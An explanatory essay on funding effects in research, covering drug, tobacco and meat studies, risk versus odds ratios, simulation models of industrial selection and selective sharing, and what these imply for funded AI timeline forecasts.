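# Funding effects on research conclusions and what they imply for AI forecasts

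## What a funding effect is and why AI forecasts might have one

A funding effect is a systematic difference in findings or conclusions between research that an interested party paid for and comparable research that it did not. The interested party is often a company with a product to sell, but it may also be a government with a policy or a foundation with a cause. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs. For example, Wyeth Pharmaceuticals introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993. Over the next decade and a half, it paid for 14 trials comparing Effexor with Prozac, an antidepressant made by its competitor Eli Lilly, and Effexor came out ahead in 12 of them. Effexor came out ahead in only one of the three trials that had other funding. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) reports these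 results and also makes a much larger comparison of psychiatric trials.

All 17 were double-blind randomised trials of the same two molecules and examined the same standard outcomes. But three trials are too few to rule out chance. If funding made no difference and the 13 wins had fallen at random among the 17 trials, a group of three would include at most one win about 12% of the time. The patients also differed, with one trial studying outpatients in Portugal and another inpatients in France. The Effexor trials therefore illustrate what a funding effect looks like, but larger comparisons are needed to establish that one exists.

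The word "comparable" matters in the definition because companies tend to pay for trials of drugs that work better to begin with, as Oostrom also found. Simply counting sponsored against independent trials would make that good judgement look like bias. Comparing trials of the same two drugs removes this problem, but the gap still doesn't show which side is wrong.

The idea of a funding effect dates from the mid-1980s, when social scientists began comparing privately funded drug studies with those funded by nonprofit organisations or government agencies (Krimsky, *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?*, 2012). Researchers have since reported the effect in several other fields. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* (2023) summarises work that finds it even between studies of equal methodological quality. A reader who checks only whether each study followed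 good methods will therefore probably miss it.

### Putting a number on the difference

Studies of funding effects report the gap between sponsored and independent studies as either a risk ratio or an odds ratio. A *risk ratio* compares shares. If 80 of 100 sponsored studies favour a product and 60 of 100 independent studies do, the risk ratio is 0.80 divided by 0.60, or 1.33, so sponsored studies favour the product a third more often. An *odds ratio* compares odds, which are the number of favourable results divided by the number of all other results. In the same example, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4, for the sponsored studies and 60 to 40, or 1.5, for the independent ones, so the odds ratio is 4 divided by 1.5, or 2.67. Both ratios equal 1 when funding makes no difference.

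| Invented counts | Sponsored studies in favour | Independent studies in favour | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results are common | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Favourable results are rare | 8 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 1.33 | 1.36 |

The risk ratio and the odds ratio are nearly equal when the outcome is rare, but the odds ratio is much further from 1 than the risk ratio when the outcome is common. For the Effexor trials, the risk ratio is 2.6 and the odds ratio is 12.

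People who write about funding effects fairly often confuse odds ratios with risk ratios. Catalog of Bias' *Industry Sponsorship bias*, an entry in an online reference work, describes a survey of review articles on second-hand smoke. Of 31 reviews whose authors had tobacco-industry ties, 29 did not find harm to health, compared with 10 of 75 (13%) by authors without such ties. The entry describes industry-funded reviews as "almost 90 times more likely" to call second-hand smoke harmless. The share of reviews cannot be 90 times higher, since 90 times 13% is far more than 100%. The raw counts give a risk ratio of 7, which is still enormous, and an odds ratio of 94, so the figure of 90 must be an odds ratio.

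The same confusion can make two reviews seem to disagree. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* gives an odds ratio of 4.05 for results that favour the sponsor, while a later review for Cochrane, an organisation that synthesises medical evidence, gives a risk ratio of 1.27. If about 70% of independent studies had favourable results, an odds ratio of 4.05 would correspond to a risk ratio of 1.29. The National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), give the Cochrane figure as "about 30 times more likely", almost certainly a mistake for 30 percent.

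### Five routes

A ratio measures the size of a gap but doesn't explain its cause. Lisa Bero, who has studied industry funding for decades, told the National Academies workshop that bias can enter when someone sets the question, chooses the method, carries out the study or decides what to publish. An imaginary research group can help distinguish five ways money can influence those decisions. The group's eight analysts estimate how fast the price of home batteries will fall. A battery maker looking for investors would like them to predict a fast decline.

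The first route is *selection*. A funder supports people or methods that already tend to reach conclusions it likes, so the literature shifts even though no individual changes their view. Two of the eight analysts extend past price curves and have always expected a fast fall in prices. The other six model the supply of metals and expect a slow one. The battery maker gives the first two a three-year grant, which they use to hire assistants and publish four times as much as before, while still believing everything they write.

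In *agenda-setting*, the funder shapes which questions, measures and comparisons people study, so the body of evidence is slanted even though each study is sound. Suppose the company commissions a report on the price of battery cells, which is dropping quickly, and nobody commissions one on the cost of installation, which has not moved in years. The report on cells is accurate, but anyone who reads only that report will expect cheap home batteries too soon.

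In *anticipation*, researchers guess what a funder would welcome and, without being asked, adjust their choices, their wording or what they leave unsaid. The grant is up for renewal, and the lead analyst has two defensible ways to treat one odd year in the data. She picks the one that gives the faster fall and moves a paragraph on metal shortages to an appendix. She may not notice that the renewal influenced either decision. Adrian Hernandez, a clinical researcher at Duke University, described a similar risk in his own work to the National Academies. He held the data from a very large trial whose sponsor had lost interest in it, and he saw that he might drift towards questions that would suit another company or agency that could fund him next. He said influence from a future sponsor is much harder to track than influence from a present one.

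*Publication bias* occurs after the work is complete, when results that suit an interested party get published more often than results that do not. Our group finishes six forecasts. Four show a fast fall, and the company's press office helps launch them. The other two show a slow fall and stay on a shared drive because nobody is waiting for them.

The last route is *overt pressure*, where the funder asks for, edits or blocks a finding. The battery maker reads a draft and tells the group to delete the slow scenario. Most people imagine this when they hear that a company paid for a study, and it does happen. Social Science Space's *The Perils of Industry Funded Research* (2019) describes an early-career academic who sought advice because her supervisor's contract with an industry funder limited what she could publish.

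More than one of these routes can operate at once. Any of them could produce the same gap in published results, so counting favourable and unfavourable studies will not show which routes produced it.

### Why the route matters

Rules on research integrity deal mainly with overt pressure and with individual researchers' finances. *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, asks authors to declare their financial ties and the sponsor's role in the study. It also tells them to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the data or their freedom to analyse and publish. An earlier statement by the committee's editors, *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*, lets a sponsor review a manuscript for perhaps 30 to 60 days so it can file patents, but forbids it to impede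 publication. The editors added that government sponsors can censor too. The US National Institutes of Health has a rule meant to keep investigators' financial conflicts from biasing the "design, conduct, or reporting" of the research it funds.

Under rules like these, the battery maker could not legally or ethically remove the slow scenario. But the two analysts who won the grant could truthfully sign every form, because they had all the data, wrote what they thought, and named their funder. Whoever wrote the accurate report on battery cells could sign too. Disclosure at least lets readers label such work, though Krimsky (2010), in *Combating the Funding Effect in Science*, objects that a label does not correct the record and only replaces "secrecy of bias" with "openness of bias". Rules can partly prevent anticipation, since leaving researchers in control of their study removes some of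 the occasions for it. Catalog of Bias considers such control necessary but doubts that it is sufficient, because researchers may still worry about how a negative result will affect their next grant.

In cardiology, drug companies shaped a whole field by choosing which sincere researchers to fund. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a disagreement among heart specialists in the late 1970s over how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. A cautious group around Harvard measured deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded the quicker method. When Winkle suspected deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, whose views were the same before and after he received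 the money, kept his funding, published prolifically and gained influence. The quicker measure became the field's default, even among researchers without industry funding. A large trial later found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying.

Scientists in industry resent the suggestion that their pay has corrupted them. Holman and Bruner quote some who call it "completely irrational" and point out that they have the same teachers, training and ethics as their colleagues in universities. This may be right as a defence of individuals, but it doesn't show that the literature is balanced.

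### Persons and literatures

Whether money changes what a person concludes is therefore a separate question from whether it changes the literature that a reader sees. Money seems not to have changed what Morganroth concluded, but it did change the cardiology literature that readers saw.

Bravo and Elliott make a similar distinction in *Industry-Funded Science and Its Consequences for Reproducibility*. They place sponsorship bias and strategic choices of method at the level of single studies and scientists, and selection, distraction and publication bias at the level of the literature and the research community. They add a third level for scientific norms and organisations. Krimsky said in an interview for *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science* that the funding effect holds "on a population scale, not on a one-to-one determinative scale", so a difference between two groups of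 studies doesn't show that the author of any one study skewed it.

If two funders with opposite interests each nudged their own researchers by the same amount, many researchers would change their conclusions, but the average of the literature might not move. Effects on individuals and effects on a literature therefore need different kinds of evidence. One could study individuals by randomly assigning some experts a client and seeing whether their judgements differ, or by following the same people before and after a grant. Studying a literature requires asking what is missing from it.

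The remedy also differs. A reader who suspects overt pressure should distrust the study, while one who suspects selection can accept every study as honest but should look for people who were not funded.

### AI forecasts and who pays for them

One standard form of artificial intelligence (AI) forecast is the *AI timeline*, a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level of ability. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI can do any office job by 2029, 50% by 2038 and 80% by 2060. A single year in a headline is usually the median of such a distribution, which is 2038 in this example.

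A *trend estimate* is a measured rate of change in AI, such as the doubling time of some measure of capability. The effects of small differences in this rate compound quickly. A quantity that doubles every six months is 16 times larger after two years, and one that doubles every four months is 64 times larger.

One common measure is the *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour, even though the model itself may need only two minutes.

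Each of these numbers depends on choices about data, definitions and model. A *specification* is one complete set of these choices, which yields one estimate. A drug trial has a standard outcome and ends after some weeks, whereas an AI forecaster has to decide how to define the ability being forecast and which past years to fit, and may wait a decade or more to learn whether the forecast was right. This leaves plenty of room for a funder's interest to affect the forecast by any of the five routes, but it doesn't show that this has happened.

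Two more terms help in checking for a funding effect. A *signed error* is the forecast minus the outcome, so averaging signed errors shows whether forecasts lean in one direction. If someone forecasts 2035 for an event that happens in 2030, the signed error is plus five years. A colleague who forecasts 2025 has a signed error of minus five years, which brings the average to zero. A *fixed-question comparison* compares differently funded answers to exactly the same question, which the Effexor trials roughly allow.

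Philanthropic foundations, AI developers, governments and investors all pay for work on these questions, and all have some stake in the answers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data and trend estimates on AI, has donors and clients from all four groups. Its public list, *Funders*, includes the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, the developers OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the European Union's AI Office and the investment firm Sequoia Capital Global Equities. Most of its money comes from grants and donations. Before it takes on a partner, Epoch AI asks whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything it publishes. This guards against overt pressure but does not affect which forecasters found a funder in the first place.

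## Formal models: how honest researchers can produce a slanted literature

Selection is hard to demonstrate from history alone. Joel Morganroth held the same views on heart drugs before and after drug companies funded him, but a sceptic can still suspect that the money kept him from changing his mind. Holman and Bruner therefore paired the history with a computer simulation of researchers whose beliefs funding could not influence, to see whether their field would still reach wrong conclusions.

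### How the heart drugs won

An irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, came before most heart attacks, so cardiologists reasoned that drugs that suppressed arrhythmias would also prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who first proposed this, warned in 1979 that the common drugs could make arrhythmias worse, and he thought the vast majority of patients with irregular beats needed no treatment. His group was the one that counted deaths, and it gave the drugs only to high-risk patients. Other researchers took positions between Lown's and Morganroth's. Some tested whether a drug could block a heart attack they had induced electrically, and they tended to find smaller benefits than researchers who only checked whether the irregular beats stopped.

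Drug companies could therefore choose among several respectable methods. They funded the quickest, convened a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring cardiac deaths was too expensive, and another that Lown's system for grading patients by risk was unsuitable for research. Morganroth explained how to analyse data on arrhythmias. Researchers with other views attended, but the organisers did not put them on the programme.

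The results of the large trial that settled the question were published in 1989. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands. Many industry-funded researchers helped lead that trial, which is hard to explain if they were protecting their sponsors.

### A simulated research community

Holman and Bruner adapted a model that the philosopher Kevin Zollman had built to study how scientists learn from each other. In their version, 20 simulated researchers choose between withholding treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, and giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. The researchers don't know these rates. In each round, every researcher picks the option she thinks is better and tries it 50 to 100 times, depending on how productive she is. She then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues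 she is connected to. She does this by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

The researchers also differ in how they measure success. The simulation gives each of them a personal success rate for each option, drawn from a normal distribution centred on the true rate. A researcher whose personal rate for the drug is 52% isn't cheating. She may be counting suppressed arrhythmias where a colleague counts survivors. The spread of this distribution represents the community's methodological diversity.

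In each round there is a 2% chance that a newcomer replaces one researcher. The newcomer starts with random beliefs and random productivity but learns her method from someone already in the community. A researcher who runs twice as many experiments as a colleague is twice as likely to be the teacher.

The model then adds industry funding, which has two parameters. A researcher qualifies for funding if her personal success rate for the drug exceeds the true rate of 45% by more than a threshold, T, so when T is 0.03 she needs a rate above 48%. The amount of funding, F, is the number of extra experiments per round that industry pays for. Holman and Bruner compared F = 0, 20 and 100.

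The money doesn't directly change anyone's beliefs or methods, but it lets the funded researchers contribute more data, which influences their colleagues at once, and train more newcomers. Suppose five of the 19 possible teachers use a method that favors the drug, and everyone runs 75 experiments a round without industry money. A newcomer then has a 26% chance of learning that method. If industry pays for 20 extra experiments for each of the five, the chance rises to 31%, and with 100 extra experiments it rises to 45%. Every newcomer who learns the method also qualifies for industry money, which makes the next newcomer even more likely to learn it.

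Even without industry, the community became less reliable as its methods became more diverse, and with moderate diversity many runs ended with everyone using the worse option. Industry funding significantly lowered the chance of reaching the right answer, even at low values of F and T, and more funding lowered it further. Holman and Bruner report broadly the same results whether the researchers had many or few connections to each other.

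When diversity was zero, industry money had no effect. Every researcher then measures the drug's success rate as exactly 45%, so nobody exceeds the threshold and industry has nobody to pick. A little diversity barely changes this. If personal rates have a standard deviation of 0.01 and T is 0.03, the chance that any of the 20 researchers qualifies at the start is under 3%. With a standard deviation of 0.03, about three qualify, and with 0.06 about six do. Because the personal rates are centred on the truth, their errors would roughly cancel out in a large literature that gave every method equal weight, but industry money makes the weights unequal.

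This kind of selection can also go undetected in comparisons of sponsored and independent studies. As unfunded researchers adopt a method that favors sponsors, as happened with arrhythmia suppression in cardiology, the gap between the two groups of studies shrinks even though the literature as a whole is getting worse.

### Adding a second funder

In Holman and Bruner's model, adding a public funder made the research community less accurate. The funder, modelled on the US National Science Foundation, supports any researcher who runs at least about 75 experiments a round. Suppose a researcher with a flattering method can run 60 experiments by herself. Industry pays for 20 more, so she qualifies for the public grant too. Her colleague with an accurate method runs 70 and gets nothing from either funder. Something like this may have happened in cardiology, where many researchers with industry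 funding also held grants from the National Institutes of Health.

The result reversed when the public funder ignored experiments that industry had paid for. The first researcher's score was then 60, she no longer qualified, and public money significantly improved the community's accuracy. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, doubt that a real agency could follow this rule. It would need to know which work industry had paid for, and researchers' disclosures of their financial ties are seriously flawed.

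They also object to a more basic assumption in the model, that industry knows every researcher's personal success rate from the start. No real company could know this, and they suspect that the assumption produces the result. They therefore build a model in which industry has to learn whom to fund. It has 100 scientists, each with their own chance of reaching the correct conclusion, averaging 55%. Over 400 rounds, industry records what its funded scientists find and becomes more likely to fund those who gave it welcome results. Half the time it chooses at random, because otherwise it would commit too early to scientists who had looked favourable by luck.

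The bias survived, contrary to what they had expected. When the scientists' methods varied widely, industry could even lead the community to agree on the false conclusion. With a second funder that picked scientists at random, the methods had to vary more before industry could prevail. Agreement on the truth still took longer than under random funding alone, and in some runs the community never reached it. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto therefore think lotteries for some research grants are worth exploring. Most real proposals for such lotteries first screen applications for quality and then draw lots among those that pass.

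The learning rule is an improvement, and it resembles how drug companies treated Robert Winkle, whom they funded until his findings went against their interests. But the new model also gives industry more power. Only funded scientists produce results, and industry can fund as many of them as it likes, so when it is the sole funder it decides which research exists, though few fields are funded by industry alone. The model also leaves out a public funder that rewards productivity, so it doesn't test Holman and Bruner's claim that such a funder makes matters worse.

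### Publicising only the convenient results

A company can mislead readers without paying for any research. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) modelled two strategies the tobacco industry used against the evidence that smoking causes cancer. One, which they call *selective sharing*, is to find and promote independent research that happens to suit the industry.

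In their model, scientists compare an established treatment that works 50% of the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Policy makers run no experiments. They start out sceptical of the new treatment, listen to some of the scientists, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A propagandist who wants them to prefer the old treatment sees all the scientists' results and sends the policy makers the ones in which the new treatment did badly. Every forwarded result is real, and no scientist hides or distorts anything. Yet under many settings, the scientists became more than 99% confident in the better treatment while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse.

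The propagandist depends on chance. If the new treatment succeeds with probability p and a study has an even number of patients, n, the probability that fewer than half of them recover is

P(x < n/2) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to i = n/2 − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i patients out of n. When p is 0.55 and each study has ten patients, 26% of honest studies point the wrong way. Twenty scientists would then supply the propagandist with about five misleading results per round. With 100 patients per study the figure is 13%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%.

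In a small example, ten teams each give 20 patients a new treatment that truly cures 55% of people. By chance, the teams record 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 cures, for a total of 110 in 200 patients, or 55%. The maker of the old treatment sends every doctor in the country only the three studies with fewer than ten cures. Each doctor's belief about the new treatment then depends on what else she reads.

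| What the doctor reads | Cures | Average cure rate | Her belief that the new treatment is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten studies, once each | 110 of 200 | 55% | 95% |
| All ten studies, and the three publicised ones again | 134 of 260 | 51.5% | 62% |
| The studies with 10, 11 and 12 cures, and the three publicised ones | 57 of 120 | 47.5% | 9% |
| Only the three publicised studies | 24 of 60 | 40% | 3% |

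The last column follows the model's logic. The doctor starts with a 25% belief in the new treatment, the average starting point for a policy maker, and considers only two possible cure rates, 55% and 45%. Each cure multiplies her odds in favour of 55% by 55/45, and each failure divides them by the same amount. Her reasoning is correct for someone who thinks she has seen a fair sample.

In the second row the doctor counts three studies twice. Weatherall and colleagues allowed this on purpose because repeating evidence tends to increase its impact. When they removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, especially on policy makers who listened to many scientists, but the overall pattern remained. A doctor who realised that the company sends her only bad news about its rival could discount that news. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policy makers might do this but did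 not test it in this model, and they warn that some reasonable-looking rules for handling unreliable sources lead to lasting polarisation.

The industry's other strategy was *biased production*, which meant paying for its own studies and publishing only the ones it liked. This form of publication bias works best with many tiny studies. Suppose a company can afford 1,000 patients. If it puts them all into one study, it will almost certainly find that the new treatment is better and have nothing to publish. If it runs 1,000 studies with one patient each, the treatment will fail in about 450 of them, and the company can publish only those. No journal would accept studies that small, but the same incentive to split patients among smaller studies applies at realistic sizes.

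A company often gains more from forwarding other people's studies to policy makers than from producing its own. If it produces studies, a larger scientific community dilutes them with independent data. But a larger community can make selective sharing more effective, because the company can choose from more results that happen to favor it, while each policy maker still listens to only a few scientists. Forwarding studies also costs less than producing them, and nobody can dismiss the forwarded studies as industry research. A comparison of sponsored and independent studies would show no gap, because the company sponsored none of them.

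People can also share results selectively with good intentions. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result from each side in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth whenever the scientists did, but balanced reporting never made them more accurate, and they often moved much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything or picked two results at random.

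Selective sharing and selection can also reinforce each other, because funding favourable methods produces more favourable results to share. Funders can select topics as well as methods, which is a form of agenda-setting. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) analyses how companies fund and share accurate, often high-quality research that still misleads people about something important. For example, the tobacco industry supported sound work on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer.

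### From a simulation to a real field

In Rubin and Šešelja's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, an exchange on a philosophy blog, Hannah Rubin argues that simple models are good at providing counterexamples. One of her examples is Holman and Bruner's simulated community, which refutes the common assumption that industry money corrupts science only by corrupting researchers. Rubin thinks a model like this can serve as a counterexample if its simulated researchers behave roughly as real people plausibly would.

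A counterexample only proves that selection *can* bias a field. Dunja Šešelja replies to Rubin that a result may survive many changes to a model and still depend on an unrealistic assumption that nobody has varied. She recommends checking models against real data, for instance by setting their parameters from publication records. People have used an influential model by Hong and Page, in which a diverse group outperforms a group of experts, to argue for diversity policies, but the result does not always hold when modellers represent expertise more realistically.

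The models of selection assume that scientists take each other's results at face value and never find out that a colleague's method makes the drug look better than it is. In practice, cardiologists did find out, after about a decade, by running a trial that counted deaths. The harm may be much smaller than the simulations suggest in a field that can run such a check early, and may last longer in a field that cannot.

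Zollman's original model is another reason for caution. It became known for showing that scientists who communicate less can be more likely to reach the truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), later work found that this holds only for difficult problems, with few scientists, small batches of evidence and little difference between the rival theories. In an earlier model by Holman and Bruner, by contrast, doctors who shared results faced a permanently biased industry agent and protected themselves by communicating *more* and learning whom to ignore.

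Weatherall and colleagues think their model is realistic enough to describe processes that could really occur, and they treat it as a supplement to the historical evidence on tobacco. That use of the model seems fair, because historians have documented the strategy and the model adds a reason to think it could have worked. How much such models explain is still a largely open question in philosophy (Šešelja 2022, *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*).

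Researchers cannot use these models to estimate the size of a funding effect in medicine or any other field. Holman and Bruner did not derive their 20 extra experiments per round from measurements of any real company's grants, so nobody can convert their results into a risk ratio. The models are more useful as a guide to where to look, because each mechanism requires certain conditions. Researchers can check for those conditions in any field, including AI forecasting, without knowing what its funders intended.

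| Mechanism | What the field must be like |
|---|---|
| Selection of researchers | Researchers already use different defensible methods that give different answers. The funder can tell which methods suit it, or learn this from past results, and can choose whom to pay. Output brings influence over colleagues and students. No early, decisive check exposes a flattering method. |
| Public money that amplifies selection | Selection is already under way, and the public funder rewards total output, including output that industry paid for. |
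| Selective sharing | The true difference is small, individual studies are small, and many scientists work on the problem. Readers follow only a few of them and don't correct for the filtering. |
| Biased production | The funder can afford many studies, can keep them small, and can leave unwelcome results unpublished. Readers see little independent work. |

Weatherall and colleagues point out that ordinary academic incentives help create the conditions for selective sharing. Universities reward researchers for publishing often, and journals prefer positive findings, so scientists on limited budgets run many small studies. In a field without a propagandist, someone can later correct the errors by pooling all the studies, but a propagandist can use the misleading ones in the meantime. Weatherall and colleagues therefore propose that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small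 ones, or that scientists combine their small studies before publishing.

Defensible methods that give different answers are easy to find outside medicine. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of selection to research on technology companies and gives an example from research on Meta, Facebook's parent company. In one internal study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect) below 0.1. A collaboration on the 2020 US election used a stricter standard that corrects for testing many outcomes at once. It found that votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after. The collaboration therefore treated the fall as not significant,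 though it would have met the standard Meta's researchers used for well-being. Testing many outcomes is a good reason to be strict, so a company that preferred the stricter standard in studies of harm could easily find researchers who sincerely defend it.

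## Comparisons of sponsored and independent studies in medicine, tobacco and nutrition

Simulations show that funding could slant a literature, but most of the evidence that it does comes from comparing published studies. Researchers collect the studies on a subject, record who funded each one and whether the outcome favored the funder, and compare sponsored studies with independent ones. They have done this many times for drugs and less often for tobacco and food. Their estimates range from a risk ratio of about 1.3 to an odds ratio of 94. Some of that range comes from differences in how researchers counted, and part of any unadjusted gap between the two groups may come from good products rather than slanted research.

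### Drugs and medical devices

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), the Cochrane review with the risk ratio of 1.27, pools existing comparisons rather than individual trials. It includes 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. One such paper might cover cholesterol drugs and another dermatology. For each outcome, the review combines the papers that had usable figures.

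| Outcome | Papers pooled | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

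The 95% interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well, so an interval containing 1 is compatible with no difference. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured the product, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones did. Lundh and colleagues rate this evidence as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The four papers on harms are inconclusive, since their interval is compatible with sponsored studies reporting favourable results anywhere from a third less often to almost three times as often as independent ones. Another 19 papers compared the size of the effects instead of counting favourable results. Their findings varied, and they reported their data too differently to combine.

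Sponsored studies did no worse than independent ones on the standard quality checks. These cover, among other things, whether the researchers allocated patients at random, hid the next allocation from the staff recruiting patients, kept track of them and reported the outcomes they had planned to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The checks cover how researchers ran a study, but not whether the comparison was useful or whether the company ran another study with a worse result and never published it.

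How authors word their conclusions seems to add to the gap. Conclusions matched results 17% less often in sponsored studies than in other studies. For instance, a trial might find no clear difference between two drugs, but its authors might still conclude that the sponsor's drug is a promising option.

### Reviews of passive smoking

*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) is the survey of second-hand smoke reviews that Catalog of Bias summarises. Barnes and Bero searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings and found 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995. The risk ratio of 7 from their counts has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 13, so chance does not plausibly explain the gap in conclusions between authors with and without tobacco-industry ties.

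Readers at the time could seldom have corrected for this. According to the BMJ news report *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, three quarters of the articles didn't disclose who had funded the research. Very few of the reviews were systematic, so most reviewers were free to choose which studies to discuss and how much weight to give each.

This comparison is cleaner than most in one respect, because every reviewer was assessing the harm of the same smoke and could in principle read the same studies, whereas drug companies may test better drugs than other researchers do. Reviewers in 1980 had less evidence than reviewers in 1995, but timing would have to coincide very closely with affiliation to explain why 94% of the reviews by industry-affiliated authors found no harm, against 13% of the rest. The counts are equally consistent with affiliation changing reviewers' minds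 and with the tobacco industry seeking out scientists who already doubted the harm.

### Food and drink

Nutrition research has less of this kind of evidence, and the estimates vary more. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) mentions two earlier analyses of drinks. Lesser and colleagues (2007) found favourable conclusions in 63% of beverage studies with industry ties, and Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues (2013) found them in 83% of industry-funded reviews of sugary drinks. Measuring a funding effect also requires the corresponding shares among independent studies.

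Teimouri and colleagues collected 500 articles on meat and health from 2014 to 2023. They counted an article as tied to the meat industry if an author worked for the industry, or declared funding from it or a conflict of interest involving it. Of the 500 articles, 78 had ties, 323 had none and 99 were unclear. The reviewers classified each article's conclusion before they knew about its ties, but a second person checked only 10% of the classifications.

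Of the 78 articles with ties, 54 (69%) had favourable conclusions, compared with 28 of the 323 without ties (9%) and 23% of the unclear group. All 16 articles with an author from the industry were favourable. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 24. Adjusting for study design and quality scores reduces it to 16.4, with an interval of 7.5 to 35.8. Teimouri and colleagues describe this as "16 times more likely", again treating an odds ratio as a risk ratio. The risk ratio from their counts is 8.

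They conclude that industry ties are the "primary driver" of favourable conclusions, but their adjustment doesn't support that because it leaves out the type of meat and the health outcome. It would compare a trial of pork and muscle strength in old age directly with a study of bacon and bowel cancer, and a pork producers' association has good reason to pay only for the first. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle gives much the same explanation in *Meat industry*, on Food Politics, where she says that food companies are unlikely to sponsor research that might find their products harmful. Both studies could be correct, and the difference between them would come from agenda-setting.

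*Industry study sponsorship and conflicts of interest* (López-Moreno, Fresán and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 clinical trials of unprocessed red meat and risk factors for heart disease. Of the 29 trials with links to the red-meat industry, 6 had favourable outcomes, 23 were neutral and none was unfavourable. Of the 15 independent trials, none was favourable, 4 were neutral and 11 were unfavourable.

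López-Moreno and colleagues also sorted the trials by what the comparison group ate. Of the 23 trials that compared red meat with other animal protein, 16 were neutral, while 7 of the 10 that compared it with plant protein were unfavourable. Beef may be about as good for the heart as other meat but worse than beans. They therefore warn that industry-funded trials comparing red meat with other animal protein may underestimate the benefit of eating less red meat. They rate the quality of the evidence behind the outcomes as low or very low.

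Other researchers have found little or no gap. *Beef Consumption and Cardiovascular Disease Risk Factors*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, reports no bias by funding source. It also rates 71% of the beef-funded trials as having a low risk of bias, compared with 40% of the others. But subgroup comparisons within a modest number of trials can easily miss a real difference, and a low-risk rating doesn't rule out a funding effect, as the Cochrane figures show. For nutrition more broadly, *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis by Rao in which industry-funded studies had only 3.2% more positive findings than other studies. Research on grains accounted for most of that difference.

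### Why the estimates are so far apart

The simplest reason is that people report different ratios. The table lists the main comparisons, with the risk ratios for passive smoking and the 500 meat articles calculated from the raw counts.

| Comparison | Favourable with industry ties | Favourable without | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lundh and colleagues, efficacy results of drugs and devices | differs by paper | differs by paper | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | not given |
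| López-Moreno and colleagues, trials with favourable or neutral outcomes | 29 of 29 | 4 of 15 | 3.75 (1.62 to 8.67) | infinite |
| Barnes and Bero, reviews finding no harm from passive smoking | 29 of 31 | 10 of 75 | 7.0 (3.9 to 12.6) | 94 |
| Teimouri and colleagues, conclusions on meat and health | 54 of 78 | 28 of 323 | 8.0 (5.4 to 11.7) | 24, or 16.4 after adjustment |

López-Moreno and colleagues call their 3.75 an odds ratio, but it is a risk ratio, calculated as 100% divided by 26.7%. The odds ratio would be infinite because no industry-linked trial had an unfavourable outcome. Switching to risk ratios also reverses the order of the last two rows. The tobacco gap looks about four times as large as the meat gap by odds ratio but is slightly smaller by risk ratio.

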